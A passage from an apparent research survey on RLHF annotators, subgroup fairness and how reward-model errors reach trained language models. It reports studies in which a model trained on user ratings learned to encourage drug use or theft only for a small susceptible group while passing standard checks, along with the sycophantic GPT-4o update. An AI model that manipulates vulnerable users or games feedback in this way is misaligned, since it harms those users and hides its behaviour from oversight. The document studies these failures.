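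A developer can partly correct for careless annotators by comparing how far each group's loss is above the lowest loss possible for that group, instead of comparing the losses themselves. In the example, the lowest possible losses are 0.50 for the majority and 0.69 for the random group. Making the two excess losses equal gives a score difference of about 0.64, so the better response still ranks first. Estimating the lowest possible loss requires knowing how consistent each group is, which is another reason to ask some annotators the same question twice.

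Training for the worst-served group doesn't help with people who are consistently wrong. If one group always prefers the answer that names the wrong president of South Africa, its lowest possible loss is zero, the same as for a group that always prefers the right answer. The training would then score the two answers equally. The choices alone aren't enough to tell which group is mistaken, or whether either is.

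Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that this depends on why the developer is asking people at all. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators:

- Extension: annotators answer as the developer would, because the developer doesn't have time to judge every case. If the developer thinks they got a case wrong, there is no reason not to overrule them.
- Evidence: annotators provide evidence about a fact, such as whether a statement is true, or about what a community believes. For facts, it matters how much the annotators know. For a community's beliefs, a range of answers may be exactly what the developer needs to measure.
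- Authority: annotators help to decide how the system should behave, as representatives of the wider population. Their choices count because of who they are, so they don't have to match an independent standard.

The case for training on the worst-served group's choices is weak under the extension role, since a group that keeps disagreeing with the developer is doing the job badly. On factual questions, a group deserves extra weight only if it knows something that others don't. Speakers of African American Language, for example, are better judges of what a sentence in that dialect means. When the question is what a community believes, the developer should estimate how common each view is, and worst-group training would distort that estimate. Under the authority role, giving a minority extra weight can be a fair way to share influence, but it needs a moral argument. Majority rule is the usual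 default, and a pure worst-group objective can let a very small group block what everyone else wants.

The annotators' role also determines which quality checks make sense. Testing annotators against the developer's own answers suits annotators whose role is to extend the developer's judgment. Checking whether annotators agree with each other is reasonable for that role and for questions of fact. But if annotators represent a population, removing those who disagree with the majority would remove views they are supposed to represent.

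Most annotators of existing datasets have a weak claim to authority. Coyne thinks authority requires a random or representative sample of the population and a developer who has agreed to be bound by the result. Crowdworkers hired through one platform aren't such a sample, and few developers have explicitly agreed to be bound.

Coyne recommends separating the questions that a single comparison mixes together and handling each appropriately. For example, a chatbot might reply to someone whose parent has just died. Whether the reply describes the legal paperwork correctly is a question of fact, and whether it follows company policy is for the developer to decide. Annotators' preferences might have authority over whether it should mention God. A worst-group objective could make sense for the question about God but be a mistake for the one about paperwork. A dataset that records only which reply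 won doesn't allow this separation.

### Telling the reward model who is asking

If two groups want different things, a reward model can satisfy both only if it has information that distinguishes them. It then gives a score r(x, y, z), where z describes the situation or the person. In the college-aid example, z could be whether the student comes from a low-income family. The reward model could then favour answers that mention the Pell Grant for students who need it and answers that omit it for others.

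*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) splits preference modeling into working out the context and judging the responses in that context. It also introduces datasets of comparisons with added context, including RPR, which MiCRo later used. Existing reward models benefited from the added context but didn't take full account of it. A reward model fine-tuned to use context did better than GPT-4 on the datasets tested.

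Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that describing the person works less well than describing the task. Neither Elle's demographic descriptions nor the personalised component in *PRISM-X* helped much. Even the reward models that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained with the annotator's objective did badly on unfamiliar combinations of objective and prompt. Annotator-conditioned reward models may still work, but these results suggest they need data in which many kinds of people judge the same kinds of prompts.

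*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues for going further and giving each user their own reward. It argues that an engineer debugging code and a student learning to program need different explanations, and that an average of the two suits neither. It cites gains of 15–30% over non-personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language tasks. To avoid learning each user's reward from scratch, a developer can split it into a part that everyone shares and a smaller part for the individual, much as SharedRep-RLHF does for groups.

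The paper calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning that it serves people with minority preferences better and nobody worse. This is plausible for length, tone and technical detail, but less so when a response affects other people, as when someone asks for help harassing a neighbour. The claim also assumes that the system has learned each user's preferences correctly, which is hardest for new users and those with unusual tastes.

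Personalised rewards also carry risks, and the same paper lists filter bubbles, value lock-in and psychological manipulation. If a user prefers responses that confirm their political views, a reward model trained on that user's choices will favour more of them. A model trained on someone's choices as a beginner may keep favouring explanations for beginners long after that person has become an expert. A system that has learned what persuades a particular person could use that to manipulate them. The paper proposes "bounded personalization", in which the same safety limits apply to everyone and responses vary only within them. Someone still has to set those limits, and people also disagree about where they should be.

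Another risk is that a reward model inferring z from a user's name or dialect may treat that person as a stereotype of their group. A group label would also be a poor way to find the people who prefer paragraphs to lists. For preferences like this, a developer can let users choose a setting, which doesn't require any information about their background.

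## Whether subgroup errors reach the finished language model

The audits described so far measure how often a reward model misranks recorded responses. But a reward model affects users only through the language model it helps to train. During that training, an error that barely lowers the reward model's accuracy can grow, shrink or have no effect.

### From a wrong score to a wrong response

The formula for the best solution under the KL penalty shows what an error can do. Suppose that on a subgroup's prompt, the reward model scores a bad response half a point higher than a good one. Training multiplies the odds of the bad response by exp(0.5/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty. If the language model only ever writes one of these two responses, it ends up writing the bad one this often:

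| Bad responses before training | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 62% | 73% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.27% | 13% |

An audit would count one wrongly ranked pair in every case, but the effect on users depends on how often the language model originally wrote the bad response and how weak the penalty is.

Whether subgroup errors reach the language model also depends on the training prompts. The formula gives the best solution for every prompt, but developers train on a limited set. If that set contains nothing like the subgroup's prompts, the wrong scores never enter training, although the language model may still apply behavior it learned from other prompts.

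The size of the subgroup doesn't appear in the formula at all. A small subgroup has little influence on what the reward model learns, but once the scores are fixed, each prompt has its own best solution. If the prompt reveals who is asking, an error that affects 2% of users can distort the responses to those users as much as an error that affects everyone. (Fairness can carry over as well, as Choi and colleagues prove under their assumptions.)

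*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives examples of errors that grew during training. After DPO on pairs labelled by an ordinary reward model, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 wrote longer responses with more bold text and more paragraph breaks. With labels from a corrected reward model, one Gemma response went from five paragraphs to six and the Llama response kept the same number. These are individual examples, not averages. Longer, more heavily formatted responses would suit people who like short, plain answers less well, and Verhoeven and colleagues had already found that reward models predict these people's choices poorly.

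### English dialects before and after training

In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared open models with 7 billion parameters at different stages of training. After pretraining, developers usually train a model to imitate example responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and then train it on preferences with RLHF or DPO. A reward model's errors normally enter only during preference training.

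The dialect test used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word. The language model got the transcript up to the correct guess and had to name the word. Before fine-tuning, the models were right about 5% or 8% of the time, depending on the base model, and accuracy differed by only about 1 percentage point between American, Indian and Nigerian English. After fine-tuning, the gap was as large as 17.1 points.

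Most of that gap appeared during supervised fine-tuning. The table shows how many percentage points two models built on Mistral 7B gained at that stage.

| | Indian English | Nigerian English | American English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral SFT | 15.2 | 20.3 | 29.3 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 20.3 | 27.9 | 36.3 |

Every group gained, and Americans gained most. Preference training then changed much less. It significantly raised accuracy on American English when it turned Mistral SFT into Zephyr, but made no significant difference when it turned OpenChat into Starling.

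Fine-tuning may not have created the gap, either. When a model is right only 5–8% of the time, its accuracy can't differ much between dialects. The model may already have been better at American English before fine-tuning, with the difference appearing in its scores only once it had learned to follow instructions.

The results also provide little evidence about human annotators. Three of the four chat models learned from GPT-4's preferences, and only Llama 2 Chat learned from people's. Meta hasn't released the version of Llama 2 Chat from before preference training, so the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference training can't be separated for that model.

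### Opinions from countries and about countries

Ryan and colleagues also compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with real answers from seven countries. On their similarity scale, Llama 2's answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion, while Llama 2 Chat's were 3.5 points closer to American opinion. Llama 2's answers were already closer to American opinion than to Jordanian opinion by 0.3 points and Chinese opinion by 1.4 points, and in Llama 2 Chat these gaps grew to 4.5 and 3.1. Similarity to German and Australian opinion changed about as much as similarity to American opinion. The other models changed in similar ways.

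Training didn't always help one group at the expense of others. Reading comprehension improved in most of the nine languages tested and never got significantly worse, even though the developers were aiming for English assistants. One likely reason is that the fine-tuning data accidentally included other languages, which made up 13.1% of the data for the Tülu 2 model. Bengali was an exception on a second task, where all four chat models became less accurate.

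Their most direct test of whether a reward model's bias reaches the language model used Starling, whose reward model is public. They collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. On average, it rated 99.4% of the other countries below the United States. Yet the language model trained with this reward model ranked the countries differently, and its ranking resembled those of other models built on Mistral.

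Ryan and colleagues conclude that a reward model has little influence on topics missing from the training prompts. That fits the formula, but they tested only one reward model on one topic. They also measured the language model's ranking by how predictable each answer was to the model, which could miss changes in what it writes.

### Style passes through more easily than values

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models so they could change one part of the training at a time. They asked copies of each model saved during training 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning on real chat logs raised one Llama model's share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, and nearly all of the increase came in the first tenth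 of training. They report that subsequent preference training on HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI judgements, changed the models' values very little.

Their figures don't fully support this. On climate change, training on UltraFeedback raised the share of supportive answers by 20 points with PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, and by 27 points with SimPO, a relative of DPO. An increase of 27 points is hard to call minimal, though the changes on abortion and immigration were smaller.

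Bhatia and colleagues offer a good explanation for the smaller effects. The preferred and rejected responses in standard datasets mostly take similar positions and differ in length, tone or wording, so the comparisons contain little information about values. To test this, they wrote pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive response was always the preferred one, support for immigration rose by 53 points with DPO and 15 with SimPO, but not at all with PPO. A weaker KL penalty let PPO move the model further, as the formula predicts.

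With ordinary preference data, preference training probably puts a subgroup with unusual tastes in style at more risk than one with unusual politics. The result may differ if a developer deliberately collects comparisons about values, as in Community Alignment.

Some biases come from the pretrained model rather than from annotators. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama differ systematically in their values from those built on Gemma. The differences reappeared when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. Recruiting more varied annotators may therefore leave part of the problem unsolved.

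### Training on one group's feedback

Training copies of a language model on different groups' judgements tests more directly whether annotators' preferences reach the model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. All groups rated responses from the same pool, which avoids much of the confounding in PRISM. The researchers then used DPO to train seven models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups.

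| Feedback compared | Trait | Difference between the trained models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liberal and conservative | emotional awareness | 4.9 points higher with liberal feedback |
| White and Black | emotional awareness | 4.6 points higher with white feedback |
| Female and male | toxicity | 3.5 points lower with female feedback |

All three differences were statistically significant, but none carried over to the other trait. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings didn't significantly change emotional awareness.

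This is good evidence that the choice of annotators can affect a finished model, at least modestly and on the trait they rated. But it doesn't show that one group's feedback is better. GPT-4o-mini scored the responses, so "higher emotional awareness" means higher by that model's standard. Black participants might have scored these responses differently, since they had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than white participants did.

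How researchers handled disagreement made a larger difference. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 24 points, compared with 16 for majority votes and 4 for using only unanimous ratings. But raters disagreed on about 85% of the responses, so the unanimous dataset was much smaller, which may explain part of its weaker result.

Researchers at Stanford University tested whether a model trained on one country's preferences in neutral conversations would pick up that country's opinions on unrelated subjects. They used DPO to train four copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, one each for the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico. Each copy was trained on about 600 PRISM comparisons from its country, all from unguided conversations. They then tested the models on international opinion surveys.

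The results showed no reliable transfer. The American and British models were about 2 points closer to their own country's opinions than to the other three countries' on average, while the Chilean and Mexican models were 3.3 and 1.6 points further from theirs. All four confidence intervals included zero. Four identical models would produce nearly the same pattern, because every model had a similarity of about 0.74 with American and British opinion and 0.70–0.72 with Chilean and Mexican opinion. If every model scored exactly 0.74 and 0.71, the "own-country advantage" would be +2 points for the American and British models and −2 for the Chilean and Mexican models without any transfer.

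The American and British models differed slightly in style, such as in how often they used colons. But a classifier identified the source of a text only 52.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for always guessing "American". This null result is weak evidence against transfer in general, because the model was tiny and 600 comparisons may be too few to teach it much.

Even training a model for a specific culture can fail to bring its answers closer to those of people in that culture. *Population Fidelity* (2026) compared models fine-tuned for German or Mexican culture with survey answers from demographic groups. The German version came closer to the real answers in only 18 of 48 comparisons within Germany, and the Mexican version did so in 18 of 48 within Mexico.

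### Harm aimed at 2% of users

The opposite risk is that a language model learns a small group's preferences too well. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for people tempted by harmful behaviour such as drug use or theft. Most users were independent-minded and rewarded sound advice. The rest, whose background text described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged the harmful behaviour.

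Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and behave properly with everyone else. The researchers got the same effect without describing the users as gullible, so other cues in the text were enough. Similar training also made Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters behave badly.

The group's small share did not prevent the problem because the model could tell the groups apart, unlike in the college-aid example. The model therefore scored highest on the training objective by giving each group what that group rewarded.

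Average checks missed the problem partly because a chatbot that harms all of the 2% of users who are susceptible, and nobody else, still behaves well in 98% of conversations. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity also don't contain the cues that triggered the behaviour, so the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse on them than the original model.

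Two remedies had mixed results. Adding safety data, including HH-RLHF, did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve scores on standard tests. Having another language model filter out harmful conversations often helped. In a separate setting, where the chatbot had been lying about failed travel bookings, the filter stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

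Williams and colleagues used simulated users and designed the susceptible ones to reward harm. Their experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to single out a small group, but not how often this happens. They expect singling out a group to be harder with paid annotators, because the language model usually has no information about who will judge its response. HH-RLHF is a partial exception, since its annotators talked to the model themselves.

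Breaking results down by group can also reveal harm from a well-meant correction. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned two models to better match the survey answers of the five groups they had represented worst. Across the other 58 groups, the average side effects were small and not statistically significant. But in one model, Bielik, the error for one group of older Chinese men more than tripled. After the correction, the five groups Bielik represented worst were all older Chinese people, whereas before they had all been American.

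### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

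Before release, offline tests were generally positive, and the small number of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. In its account, OpenAI describes the A/B measures as aggregates, such as ratings and usage patterns, and gives no breakdown by subgroup.

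In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) add that people in the A/B test were more likely to return to this version daily. They also report that OpenAI went back to a March version that was itself too sycophantic. The newspaper found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

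A group that small would be very hard to detect in an A/B test. About 70 of every 100,000 users would belong to it, and if all of them switched from approval to disapproval, the approval rate would fall by 0.07 percentage points. They might not even disapprove, because someone who believes a chatbot's false confirmation may be grateful for it.

Still, the update isn't a clear case of a hidden subgroup. Many ordinary users found it absurdly flattering within days, which suggests that short-term ratings were a poor measure of what people in general wanted. The reported crises also spanned several months and more than one version, so the April reward signal can't have caused them all.

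Some people preferred the warmer GPT-4o. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day, and that some were protesting against its colder successor. Those users' ratings would have favoured the behaviour that OpenAI was trying to remove.

### What developers disclose

In *Who's in Charge?*, published by Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort people's beliefs, make their moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. The most common severe problem, potential distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe problems of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those about software, which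 made up around 40% of the total.

Conversations with moderate or severe problems got a thumbs-up more often than usual. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. On synthetic prompts, it sometimes preferred the more disempowering response. This is unusually direct evidence that user ratings and a reward model can share a weakness. However, users choose when to leave ratings, and the test doesn't show how much the reward model contributed to the conversations with Claude. The results are also broken down by topic and type of harm, so they don't show whether the reward model agrees less with some groups of annotators.

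Information about the annotators is often missing too. Ryan and colleagues note that OpenAI reported annotator demographics for InstructGPT, but most human preference datasets released since have not included them.

Outsiders can test whether a deployed chatbot serves Nigerian English speakers worse than Americans, but they can rarely find out why, because the cause could be pretraining, supervised fine-tuning or any of several reward signals. OpenAI, for example, combines signals about correctness, safety and whether users like a response, so one signal may cancel another's error or make it worse. To trace a gap to a reward model, researchers would need that reward model, the training prompts, and the language model from before and after preference training. Ryan and colleagues could compare Starling's reward model with its language model because both were public, but outsiders can't make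 that comparison for ChatGPT or Claude.
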